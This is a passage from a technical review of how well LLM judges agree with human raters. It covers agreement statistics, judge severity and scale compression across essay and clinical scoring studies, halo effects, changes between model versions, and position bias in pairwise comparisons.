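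The human half of this comparison is partly hypothetical because the existing datasets held only people's single answers. The researchers inferred response sets from those answers by assuming a range of rates at which people would have accepted the other label, and they took that range from the judges' behaviour. The experiments therefore show that the ranking can reverse at plausible rates, but not how often it reverses with real people.

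The easiest remedy is to leave less to raters' judgment. A yes-or-no question can include a "maybe" option with a rule for using it, and a grading rubric can specify whether a missing citation caps the score. If some items are still ambiguous, raters can mark every score they would accept. If raters have already given single answers, Guerdan and colleagues found that about 100 items rated in both formats were enough to recover most of the benefit. If that is impossible, they recommend comparing the spread of human scores on each item with the spread of the judge's scores over repeated calls, rather than comparing majority scores.

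### Measuring agreement

The simplest statistic is exact agreement, the share of texts to which the judge and the people give the same score. Some of that agreement would occur by luck. Cohen's kappa subtracts it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the sum, over all scores, of the share of texts that people give that score times the share that the judge gives it. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the level expected by chance, and negative below that.

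Ordinary kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Quadratic weighted kappa counts each disagreement by the square of its size:

quadratic weighted kappa = 1 − Σ (i − j)² O(i, j) / Σ (i − j)² E(i, j)

Here O(i, j) is the share of texts that people score i and the judge scores j, and E(i, j) is the share expected by chance. The fraction is the average squared difference between the two sets of scores, divided by the average squared difference if the judge's scores were shuffled among the texts. This statistic is the most common in research on essay marking, according to the research synthesis *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025).

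Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson's correlation measures how close their relationship is to a straight line, and Spearman's does the same with ranks, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Either can be high even when the two sets of scores are not equal.

If people give the scores 2, 3, 4 and 5 equally often across a set of texts, and a judge always scores each text one point lower, exact agreement is 0. The two sets of scores overlap at 2, 3 and 4, so chance agreement is 3 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.1875, and kappa is (0 − 0.1875) / (1 − 0.1875) = −0.23. Every squared difference is 1, while shuffled scores would give an average of 3.5, so quadratic weighted kappa is 1 − 1/3.5 = 0.71. The correlation is 1.

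Now compare a second judge that gives a 3 where people give a 2, a 2 where they give a 3, a 5 for a 4 and a 4 for a 5:

| Statistic | Always one point lower | Swaps neighbouring scores |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% | 0% |
| Agreement within one point | 100% | 100% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 | −0.33 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Pearson's correlation | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (ordinal) | 0.69 | 0.60 |

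Both judges miss every score by exactly one point. Adding one point to each of the first judge's scores would make them all correct, but no constant adjustment would correct the second judge's scores. Only the correlation clearly distinguishes the two judges, and correlation alone would not show that the first scores too harshly, because judges with equal correlations can differ widely in harshness.

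The last row is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing scores, so it is useful for measuring agreement within a human panel. The user also chooses how to measure the distance between two scores. The ordinal version counts how many of the collected ratings lie between them, so unlike quadratic weighted kappa, it doesn't assume that the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 4 to 5. *Rating Roulette* (2025) used the ordinal version for SummEval's ratings and adapted the distance to the type of score in other benchmarks.

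The intraclass correlation needs care because it has several versions. *DV-World* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that produce charts, reports the absolute-agreement version, but the formula it prints is for the consistency version, which ignores constant shifts. For the judge that always scores one point lower, the consistency version is 1 and the absolute-agreement version is 0.71.

Most of these statistics also depend on how varied the texts are. If people gave only 3s and 4s, the judge that scores one point lower would have a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.33 instead of 0.71, even though it scored in the same way. A kappa from varied student essays therefore can't be compared with one from uniformly good chatbot answers.

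### The audit of 21 judges

The largest comparison between exact agreement and kappa is the June 2026 audit by Norman and colleagues, which collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges. It used 2,391 pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, 350 pairs from JudgeBench in which one answer is objectively correct, and 2,981 pairs from RewardBench in which people had chosen one response and rejected the other. All judges ran at temperature zero, with reasoning switched off or minimized on most models that offered it. The audit also tested for position bias and a preference for longer answers in separate runs.

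| Judge | MT-Bench exact | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench exact | JudgeBench kappa | RewardBench exact | RewardBench kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 0.51 | 96% | 0.84 | 96% | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 0.49 | 96% | 0.88 | 94% | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 0.46 | 81% | 0.61 | 94% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0.45 | 67% | 0.31 | 88% | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 0.47 | 66% | 0.28 | 89% | 0.77 |

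On MT-Bench, exact agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. Norman and colleagues attribute this to chance agreement of about one third, since verdicts can be A, B or a tie, but that rate is too low to explain the gap. With chance agreement of one third, 85% exact agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / 0.67 = 0.78, far above the 0.51 or less that they measured.

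Ties probably explain most of the rest. The exact-agreement figures leave out pairs that people called a tie, while the kappas apparently include them. In the original MT-Bench experiment of 2023, GPT-4's agreement with people fell from 85% to 66% when ties were counted. If the three verdicts were equally common, 66% agreement would give a kappa of 0.49. RewardBench, which has no human ties, supports this explanation. Chance agreement there is 50%, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's 95.6% agreement should give a kappa of 0.91, and the measured value was 0.90. The low MT-Bench kappas therefore do show disagreement, but much of it seems to be about whether two answers are equally good.

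The judges' ranking by kappa also differs between the benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 came seventeenth on MT-Bench and fifth on JudgeBench. The MT-Bench ranking means little, since all 21 kappas lie between 0.38 and 0.51, compared with a range of 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues recommend testing a judge on at least two benchmarks, one that records preferences and one that records correctness, and treating kappa as the main result.

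### When one label dominates

Kappa can also mislead, because it can be low even when raters almost always agree. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two people scored a sample of models on several attributes. They agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute and on all 14 for another, yet kappa was reported as 0 for both. Nearly every model had received the same score, so the agreement expected by chance was as high as the actual agreement. When both raters give every model the same score, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, which the analysis recorded as 0.

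Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, left kappa out of their results for this reason. Two people checked 200 pairs of answers meant to be equivalent. They agreed on 92% of the pairs, and both chose "equivalent" for 183. If all 16 disagreements were between "equivalent" and some other label, kappa would be only about 0.1.

Zhao and colleagues reported two alternatives to kappa, PABAK (0.84) and Gwet's AC1 (0.92). PABAK sets chance agreement to the level expected if all labels were equally common, which is 0.5 for two labels. If q is the average share of the more common of two labels, kappa's chance agreement is roughly q² + (1 − q)² and AC1's is 2q(1 − q). Both equal 0.5 when the labels are equally common. When one label makes up 95% of the ratings, kappa's chance agreement is 0.905 and AC1's is 0.095.

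However, AC1 can be high even when the judge is useless. Suppose 95% of a chatbot's answers are safe and the judge calls every answer safe. Exact agreement is 95% and AC1 is about 0.95, although the judge misses every unsafe answer. Kappa is 0, which is more useful here. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) explains that chance agreement is always calculated from a model of how raters would behave without real agreement. It cites a warning by Vach and Gerke that AC1 changes this model instead of repairing kappa.

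For yes-or-no labels, *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) instead recommends averaging the share of bad outputs that the judge flags and the share of good outputs that it passes. A judge that calls everything safe then scores 50%, the same as tossing a coin. This average, called balanced accuracy, is equivalent to Youden's J, which is the sum of the two shares minus 1. J determines how much of a real difference between AI systems the judge's labels preserve. If one system misbehaves 10 percentage points more often than another and the judge has a J of 0.6, the flagged rates will differ by 6 points, provided that the judge's error rates are the same for both systems. The same reasoning applies to ordinal scores once someone sets a pass mark.

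Linear and quadratic weighted kappas can also become unstable when most items get the same score. This happened with two annotators on several ordinal scales in *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which tested software that extracts the reasoning from court judgments. Pearson's correlation was also affected, but less. On a count that varied more from item to item, linear kappa was 0.91, quadratic kappa was 0.85 and Pearson's correlation was 0.86.

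A large gap between agreement and kappa can have causes other than the paradox. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found kappas of 0.59 to 0.88 across ten medical studies. One study had 80% agreement but a kappa of 0.59, which the review attributed to a dominant category. But those two figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.51, which is roughly what two equally common labels would give. A short table of how often people and the judge gave each combination of scores would show whether one category dominated. Where one score does dominate, the better remedy is to collect more texts that deserve other scores, because fourteen models with the same score can't show whether two raters would recognise a bad one.

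### How much agreement varies by task

A judge validated on one task may fail on another. Bavaresco and colleagues tested judges on JUDGE-BENCH (unrelated to JudgeBench), a collection of 20 datasets containing more than 70,000 items with human labels or scores. They measured agreement using Cohen's kappa for labels and Spearman's correlation for graded scores. GPT-4o averaged a kappa of 0.28 and a correlation of 0.50, the highest or joint highest of the main models.

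Those averages cover a wide range. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.84 for deciding which of two responses followed an instruction better, and 0.58 when the examples were designed to mislead. For rating the safety of chatbot conversations in the DICES datasets, it was between −0.20 and −0.24, so GPT-4o agreed with people less often than expected by chance. The best judge also changed from task to task. On SummEval's graded scores, the open model Mixtral 8x22B reached 0.54 and GPT-4o reached 0.35.

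People agree less on some tasks than on others, so Bavaresco and colleagues estimated how well a single person matched the pooled human ratings wherever several people had rated the same items. For the quality of generated recipes, GPT-4o reached 0.78 and a single person 0.65. For conversations on set topics, GPT-4o reached only 0.26 and a single person 0.56, so human disagreement can't explain GPT-4o's low result. All the judges also agreed better with people about human-written text than about text from language models, although most LLM judges are meant to grade model output.

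These models date from 2024, but newer judges have improved far less on preferences than on correct answers, so a good result on one task is still weak evidence about another.

### What to report

A report on an LLM judge's agreement with human raters should first describe who the raters were, how many rated each text, what instructions they had and whether they saw one another's scores. Seeing other raters' scores can raise agreement considerably. In SummEval, Krippendorff's alpha among the experts rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second, after they had seen their colleagues' ratings.

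The judge's result needs a human baseline calculated in the same way. On SummEval's coherence ratings, one expert's scores correlated at 0.56 with another's and at 0.72 with the average of the other two, because an average contains less noise. The judge's correlation with the average of all three was 0.57, which is close to the first figure but well below the second, the fairer comparison because it also uses an average. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) includes a human baseline in its test, calling a judge human-like if its average kappa is within one standard deviation of the human average, which was 0.80. A judge that agrees with people more than they agree with each other could fail, so the test measures resemblance to a typical rater rather than accuracy.

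Measuring agreement usually takes more than one statistic. *MAASAI* (2026), a test of an AI system for analysing astronomical data, measures agreement among its human reviewers with Krippendorff's ordinal alpha, then compares the judge with their individual ratings by exact agreement, agreement within one point and quadratic weighted kappa. A separate comparison uses the median human score for each answer. High correlation with low exact agreement would suggest that the judge's errors follow a pattern, such as a constant shift, that a correction could remove. Where one label dominates, as with refusals in safety tests, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside kappa and alpha, so that readers can tell inconsistent judging from an artefact of the statistic.

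Every agreement figure also needs a confidence interval. If a judge agrees with people on 80 of 100 texts, the 95% interval runs from about 72% to 88%, and the agreement rates of many competing judges will fall within it. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports a 95% interval for each judge's kappa, alongside the ten kappas between pairs of its five human annotators. It computed the intervals by bootstrapping, which recalculates the statistic on many random resamples of the items. When several texts share a source, the resampling has to keep texts from the same source together. SummEval has 16 summaries of each article, so Narayanan resampled articles instead of single summaries. The gap between the judge's coherence correlations with experts and with crowdworkers was 0.54, with an interval from 0.47 to 0.60.

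Finally, published data should include the individual ratings, with each rater and panel labeled. Narayanan could compare the two panels only because SummEval kept their ratings separate. The same analysis can't be run on one popular copy of the dataset because it contains a single averaged score per summary.

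## How judges use the scale differently from people

Two judges can rank essays equally well and still disagree about which ones should pass, because they use the scale differently. Researchers have studied these differences in human examiners for about a century, and the same methods work on LLM judges. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) applied them to 12 judges and 2,377 student essays, after fixing the hypotheses and analyses before collecting any scores.

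Of those essays, 977 were practice answers for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which is marked out of 1,000, with up to 200 points for each of five competencies. The other 1,400 came from four sets of American school essays, and two trained people had marked each essay. The judges were Claude, Nova, Llama and Qwen models. Each model scored every essay three times at a temperature of 0.7, except that Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable before it could score the American essays.

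### Severity

The average difference between a judge's scores and the human scores on the same texts measures the judge's severity. On the ENEM essays, the twelve judges ranged from 30 points above the human scores to 189 points below them on average, yet their correlations with the human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. The table shows six of the twelve.

| Judge | ENEM: average difference (points of 1,000) | ENEM: correlation | American essays: average difference (% of range) |
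|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | −19.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | −11.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | −21.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 | −31.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | −17.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | −18.4 |

Correlation does not measure severity, because shifting all of a judge's scores by the same amount leaves it unchanged. Quadratic weighted kappa falls when a judge is severe, but you can't tell from Sonnet 4.6's kappa of 0.25 that it marks 189 points low. Subtracting each judge's severity did not detectably change which judges had the highest kappas, although the test could only have detected changes of about 0.11 or more.

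The human baseline on ENEM is uncertain because the scores come from websites where students submit practice essays, and the published data don't record who marked which essay. Llama 3.3 70B may look lenient only because those markers were strict. The 219-point spread among the twelve judges doesn't depend on how strict the markers were, because all twelve judges scored the same essays.

The American essays give a better human baseline. On each of the four sets, the two trained people's average scores differed by 0.7 to 1.0% of the score range, while the eleven remaining judges' averages spanned 15 to 33% of it. Eleven raters would span a wider range than two by chance alone, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. By that measure, the judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the trained people's.

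Sunkavalli then split the variance of all the ENEM scores by source. The last column below is the square root of each variance, which gives the typical size of that source's effect in points.

| Source of variation | Share of variance | Typical size |
|---|---|---|
| Essay | 56.7% | 117 points |
| Judge's overall severity | 16.7% | 64 points |
| Judge's opinion of a particular essay | 14.3% | 59 points |
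| Repeated calls to the same judge | 7.8% | 43 points |
| Exam question | 3.5% | 29 points |
| Judge's severity on a particular question | 1.0% | 16 points |

These shares depend on the sample, which Sunkavalli chose to cover the whole range of human scores. They show that severity is only narrowly the largest difference between judges. Correcting each judge's average would remove the 64-point effect but leave the 59-point one.

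Some of these leftover disagreements depend on which quality is being scored. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted a statistical model of severity and cutpoints to the scores that 17 small open LLMs and human raters gave the SummEval summaries. The LLMs' scores departed most from the model's predictions on factual consistency, while the human scores departed most on coherence.

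### Stability without accuracy

Sunkavalli measured how repeatable each judge's scores were with a coefficient called dependability:

dependability = essay variance / (essay variance + call variance / k)

Here k is the number of calls averaged for each essay. With the average figures above, dependability is 13,716 / (13,716 + 1,877) = 0.88 for one call and 0.96 for three. Nine of the twelve judges reached 0.80 with one call, and the other three needed two calls. But the formula doesn't use human scores, so a judge that marked every essay 189 points too low could still have a dependability of 1.

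Averaging more calls would hardly help Sonnet 4.6. With three calls per essay, its root mean square error (the square root of the average squared difference from the human score) was 243 points. If its calls varied as much as the average judge's, averaging an unlimited number of calls would reduce that error only to about 242. Removing its severity would reduce the error to about 153, some of which comes from error in the human scores.

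On three of the four sets of American essays, a second trained person was more accurate than any LLM judge. Sunkavalli used the root mean square difference between the two people's scores as the benchmark. On those three sets, the best judge's error was 0.85 points against 0.63 for the people, 0.69 against 0.52, and 3.54 against 1.88. On the remaining set, Qwen3-32B beat the benchmark, with an error of 2.63 points against 2.74.

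Random sampling doesn't cause severity either. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 removed between 38% and 100% of the variation between calls, depending on the judge, but changed no judge's average score by more than 9 points out of 1,000.

### Severe on one task, lenient on another

Most judges in the audit were severe, but a model's severity varied between essay sets. Llama 3.3 70B was the only lenient judge on the ENEM essays, but it scored the American essays too low by 19% of the score range. Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest judge on the ENEM essays but only the sixth harshest of eleven on the American essays.

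How harshly judges score also depends on the form of the rubric. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall ENEM score instead of five competency scores, the judges' severity shifted by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores in one direction and up to 0.41 in the other. Rewording the Portuguese rubric barely changed the order of the judges from harshest to most lenient, but rewording the English one changed it considerably.

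A July 2026 test in Arabic found that most LLM judges were lenient. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026) had native speakers write 103 questions about Egyptian and Iraqi dialect and culture, then grade 302 answers from three AI models. Their rubrics added points for required content and subtracted points for errors. Five LLM judges applied the same rubrics, and none graded answers from its own provider.

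| Judge | Average difference from the human score | Average absolute difference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −1.1 | 10.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | +2.0 | 13.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +3.3 | 10.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +6.1 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | +6.6 | 12.4 |

The figures are percentage points of the maximum score. Grok 4.3 had the largest absolute difference but one of the smallest average differences, because its generous and harsh errors partly cancelled out.

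The design may have created some of this leniency. Human graders read each answer first and wrote deductions only for the errors they noticed. A judge could miss one of those errors, which raised the score it gave, but it couldn't deduct points for an error the human had overlooked. Also, only one person graded each answer, and the Egyptian graders were more lenient than the Iraqi ones. The result is therefore weaker evidence of judges' leniency than the American essays are of their severity.

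Newer judges can still be severe. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in September 2026 on seven collections of essays, dialogues and answers that people had graded on ordinal scales. On six of the seven, all three judges gave lower average scores than the human graders.

The gap was largest on ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by school students learning English. On a five-level scale for grammar, Gemini averaged 0.99 levels below the human scores and Luna 1.95. About a quarter of a level of that gap arose because Rao and Callison-Burch rounded half-levels in the human average up. When they added one level to every judge score across all six traits, Gemini's exact agreement with people rose from 30% to 60% and Luna's from 14% to 47%. Two human raters agreed with each other 51% of the time.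 The researchers chose this shift on the same essays they tested it on, so the gains may be somewhat smaller on new ones.

### Scale compression

A judge can also have the right average and still score weak work too high and strong work too low. In this invented example on a scale of 0 to 10, both judges correlate perfectly with people:

| | Weakest texts | | | | Strongest texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
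| Human score | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Severe judge | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Compressed judge | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The severe judge always scores one point low. The compressed judge's errors range from +2 to −2 but average zero, so its average difference wouldn't reveal them. On the latent scale, the severe judge's cutpoints are all shifted up. The compressed judge's low cutpoints are shifted down and its high ones up, which makes the extreme scores hard to reach.

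Comparing a judge's errors across texts grouped by human score can't show on its own that the judge compresses the scale. On the ENEM essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 points below it for the strongest fifth, but a judge with no compression can produce the same pattern.

Suppose 100 essays all deserve a 3. A human rater gives 60 of them a 3 but mistakenly gives 20 a 2 and 20 a 4. A judge that correctly gives every essay a 3 will look one point too generous on the essays the human scored 2 and one point too harsh on those the human scored 4. This is an example of regression to the mean. A rater's highest scores tend to include texts the rater overrated, and the lowest scores tend to include texts the rater underrated, so an independent measurement of either group is usually closer to the average.

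To separate this effect from real compression, a researcher can add a second human rater, group the essays by the first rater's scores, and compare the judge with the second rater. If the two raters' mistakes are independent, the second will also average 3 on the essays the first called weak, and the perfect judge's apparent error disappears. Any difference that still changes from weak essays to strong ones must come from the judge.

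Sunkavalli ran this test on the four sets of American essays. On two of them, all eleven judges scored lower relative to the second human rater as quality rose. The median change was 0.72 points on a scale with a range of 5 and 3.28 points on one with a range of 12. The third set showed no compression. On the fourth, which contained long stories, the pattern reversed, with a median change of 2.04 points on a scale with a range of 25. The ENEM essays had only one human score each, so their figures of +62 and −216 probably overstate the compression.

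Compression also appears as a shallow slope when someone fits a line that predicts the judge's score from the human one:

slope = correlation × (standard deviation of judge scores / standard deviation of human scores)

A slope below 1 doesn't prove that the judge uses less of the scale, because a low correlation also lowers the slope. On ELLIPSE, Rao and Callison-Burch found a slope of 0.50 when they predicted one human rater's scores from the other's, although both raters used the scale in much the same way. The LLM judges' slopes were at most 0.44. This comparison slightly favours the judges, because their scores are compared with the average of two people's scores.

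Counting how often a judge uses each score helps to explain a shallow slope. On ELLIPSE, people gave one of the top two levels in 25% of their ratings, while no LLM judge did so in more than about 4% of its scores. But Luna gave the lowest level in 24% of its scores (376 of 1,548), compared with 0.4% for people (11 of 3,096). Luna's main problem was therefore severity, because it rarely gave high scores but often gave low ones.

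Medical scoring provides a clearer case of judges avoiding both ends of the scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, May 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on the Clock Drawing Test, which clinicians use to screen for cognitive impairment. A patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a rater scores it from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The researchers chose 597 drawings, about 100 at each human score.

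GPT-5 came within one point of the human score on 92% of the drawings, about the same as the 91% for an image classifier trained on human scores. It was much less accurate at the ends of the scale. It gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that people had scored 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that people had scored 5. It gave a 5 to only 22 of those 100. The other LLM judges also gave scores closer to the middle, and GPT-5 showed the same pattern on a separate collection of 386 drawings from Thailand.

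Regression to the mean affects this test too, because the researchers grouped the drawings by a single human score. A rater at either end of a scale can also err only towards the middle. The trained classifier partly controls for both effects. It erred towards the middle on 25.6% of drawings, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5, so any imperfect rater would probably make most of these errors. The difference of about eight percentage points is the evidence for central tendency, the avoidance of extreme scores.

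Zhang and colleagues argue that GPT-5 could recognize extreme cases but was reluctant to score them as such. Their figures fit that explanation at the bottom of the scale, where GPT-5 gave 0s to 34 of the drawings that people had scored 0 and to only two of those they had scored 1. It could tell the two groups apart, but its cutpoint for a 0 was too low. At the top, it gave 5s to 26 of the drawings that people had scored 4 and to 22 of those they had scored 5. A reluctant rater would still give more 5s to the better drawings, so GPT-5 seems to have had trouble telling a 4 from a 5.

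These errors matter most near a cutoff. If a score of 3 or below counts as a sign of impairment, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 72% of the drawings that people had scored 4 or 5, and GPT-5 flagged 19%.

*MAGIC* (Jordan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found similar clustering in a sample of only 48 essays. Gemma 3 12B's scores for individual writing traits bunched near the middle of the scale, while people used the whole range.

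### Halo

Halo occurs when one overall impression drives the scores on separate criteria. A high correlation between a judge's scores for grammar and argument isn't enough to show it, because good writers tend to do well on both. Sunkavalli therefore fitted a Rasch model, which predicts each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the rater and the difficulty of the criterion, and measured halo by how strongly the prediction errors correlate across criteria. If a judge scores an essay higher than the model predicts on grammar, argument and vocabulary, an overall impression may be raising all three scores.

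By this measure, the judges' average halo on the five ENEM competencies was 0.26. The trained people who marked the American essays had values between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set and about 0.26 on another. On average, the judges seemed to show more halo than people, by slightly more than the threshold Sunkavalli had set in advance. But the comparison was between judges marking Portuguese essays and people marking English ones, using different criteria.

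Sunkavalli then had the judges score the same traits of the same American essays as the people, and fitted one model to all the raters of each set. The result reversed:

| Essay set | Judges' range | Judges' median | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

This doesn't establish that people show more halo than judges. The same two people's values were between 0.00 and 0.26 in a model without the judges. They probably rose when the judges were included because eleven judges outweigh two people in the model's estimate of an essay's quality. A person who likes an essay more than the judges do will then score above the prediction on every trait, and that disagreement will be counted as halo. Sunkavalli also ran the matched check only after seeing the first result, and considers the question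 unresolved until someone repeats the comparison with a plan fixed in advance.

Scoring each competency in a separate call can reduce halo. When six of the cheaper judges rescored 125 ENEM essays this way, their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. The extra calls cost more, but they are worthwhile when students will receive the separate scores as feedback.

Judges that score one criterion per call also seem to process each criterion differently. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B score the SummEval summaries this way and examined the models' internal activity. Each of the four criteria had its own set of internal features that responded differently to summaries the experts had rated high and low. The scores could still show a halo effect.

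### Changes between model versions

A new version of a model can be a much harsher or more lenient judge than the old one. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of models on the ENEM essays:

| Older and newer model | Change in average score (points of 1,000) | Change in weighted kappa (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.03 to +0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.13 to −0.09 |
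| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.02 to 0.00 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.12 to +0.17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.01 to +0.03 |

All five changes in average score were larger than chance would explain. Their direction varied even within one model family, as Sonnet became more lenient in one update and much harsher in the next. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two years, its average could fall by 133 points, about three-quarters of a standard deviation of the human scores, even if the students' writing had not changed.

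Weighted kappa changed along with severity in four of the five pairs. This contradicted Sunkavalli's prediction that severity would change while agreement with people stayed the same, so that users who tracked only agreement would miss the change. Correlation is worse than weighted kappa at detecting changes in severity. Between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, correlation rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.53, while severity more than tripled.

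All the models ran on Amazon's Bedrock platform, so changes in the software that serves them could have contributed to these differences. Users of a hosted judge see the combined effect of changes to the model and to that software. They can detect most such shifts by having the old and new versions score the same small set of texts, but only while the old version is still available, and Sonnet 4 became unavailable in the middle of the audit.

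### Possible causes

Vague rubric wording is one possible cause. On ELLIPSE, level 3 for grammar means "some errors" and level 4 "minimal errors", while level 4 for cohesion includes features a reader can point to, such as transitional words. On average, Luna scored grammar 1.95 levels lower than people did, but cohesion only 0.52 levels lower. Gemini scored them 0.99 and 0.62 levels lower. This fits the explanation, but Rao and Callison-Burch did not rewrite the grammar levels to see whether the gap would close. Sunkavalli's experiments show that changing a rubric's form or wording can change how severely a judge scores, but they don't show that vagueness is responsible.

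A clear rubric can also penalize something that the human raters ignored. The fluency rubric that Haldar and colleagues gave their judges required text without formatting problems, and SummEval's summaries are entirely in lower case. Krippendorff's alpha between the judges' fluency scores and the experts' was −0.42 for Gemma and −0.11 for Qwen. The researchers then trained a simple ordinal regression to predict the experts' ratings from a few dozen features of each model's internal activity, and alpha rose to 0.56 for Gemma and 0.60 for Qwen. The models' internal activity apparently reflected differences in fluency that their scores did not. However, the regression was trained on 1,280 expert ratings, so part of its advantage came from fitting the way the experts used the scale.

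Judges may also lack reference points. An examiner who has marked hundreds of essays by language learners knows what a typical one looks like, whereas a judge may be comparing the essay with everything in its training data. Rao and Callison-Burch found some evidence for this in two collections of chatbot replies that defined "engaging" identically. People gave the top score in 59% of their ratings in one collection and 35% in the other. The judges scored 0.73 to 1.03 levels below people in the first and at most 0.31 below in the second, as if people had adjusted their standard to the collection and the judges had not. The collections differed in other ways too, so this isn't a controlled test.

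Zhang and colleagues tested reference points by adding 30 scored drawings to GPT-5's prompt, five for each score. With these examples, GPT-5 gave a 5 to 52% of the drawings with a human score of 5, up from 22%. The share of human 0s it matched rose only from 35% to 41%. The examples partly solved the problem, mostly at the top of the scale, where GPT-5 had struggled to tell a 4 from a 5.

The training that makes chatbots agreeable or cautious may also affect how they use the scale. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people avoid extreme ratings and that models learn to do the same when developers train them on human preferences. They did not test this, but they did test whether medical language in the prompt was making GPT-5 cautious. When they removed it, the share of human 5s that GPT-5 matched fell from 22% to 5%, so the medical language had been helping. Agreeableness could explain the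 lenient judges in the Arabic test, but not the severe ones on ENEM, the American essays and ELLIPSE. None of these researchers compared the same model's scores before and after preference training, which would test the explanation directly.

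## Position bias: when order changes the verdict

A pairwise comparison has to put one output before the other, and many LLM judges favour one of the two slots regardless of what it contains. Researchers can measure this position bias without human labels, because swapping two outputs can't change which one is better.

### The swap test

A swap test gives the judge each pair twice, once with output A in the first slot and once with output B there. The tester then translates both verdicts from slots back into outputs and counts the outcomes:

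| Verdict with A first | Verdict with B first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | Consistent winner (likewise B and B) |
| A | B | First slot twice |
| B | A | Second slot twice |
| Tie | Tie | Stable tie |
| Tie | A or B | Tie in one order only (likewise the reverse) |

The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same slot in both orders. Counts for the first and second slots should be reported separately, because opposite errors can cancel out in the overall vote split. A judge that picks the first slot twice on 12% of pairs and the second slot twice on another 12% gives each slot half of its votes, but its verdict changes with the order on 24% of pairs.

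An LLM judge sometimes gives different verdicts on the same prompt. Repeating some pairs in the same order shows how many flips to expect from this random variation alone.

### A model of the order effect

The Bradley-Terry model needs only one more term to include position bias:

logit P(first slot wins) = quality of first − quality of second + b

The logit, or log-odds, of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). A positive b favours the first slot and a negative b the second. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) fitted this model to 21 LLM judges, each with its own b.

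When two outputs are equally good, a judge with b = 0.8 picks the first slot with probability 1 / (1 + e^−0.8) = 0.69. If the two calls are independent, it picks the first slot twice with probability 0.69² = 0.476 and the second slot twice with probability 0.31² = 0.096, so its verdict flips on 57% of such pairs. An unbiased judge would be guessing and would flip on 50%. The bias therefore barely changes the flip rate here, but it is obvious from the ratio of the two same-slot counts, which is about five to one.

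That ratio also gives a quick estimate of b:

b = ½ × ln(first slot twice / second slot twice)

Under the model, this formula works for any mixture of close and one-sided pairs, because the quality differences cancel. The flip rate, however, depends on that mixture. With b still at 0.8 but a quality gap of 3, the judge picks the same slot in both orders on only 12% of pairs. Flip rates from two benchmarks are therefore comparable only if their pairs are about equally close.

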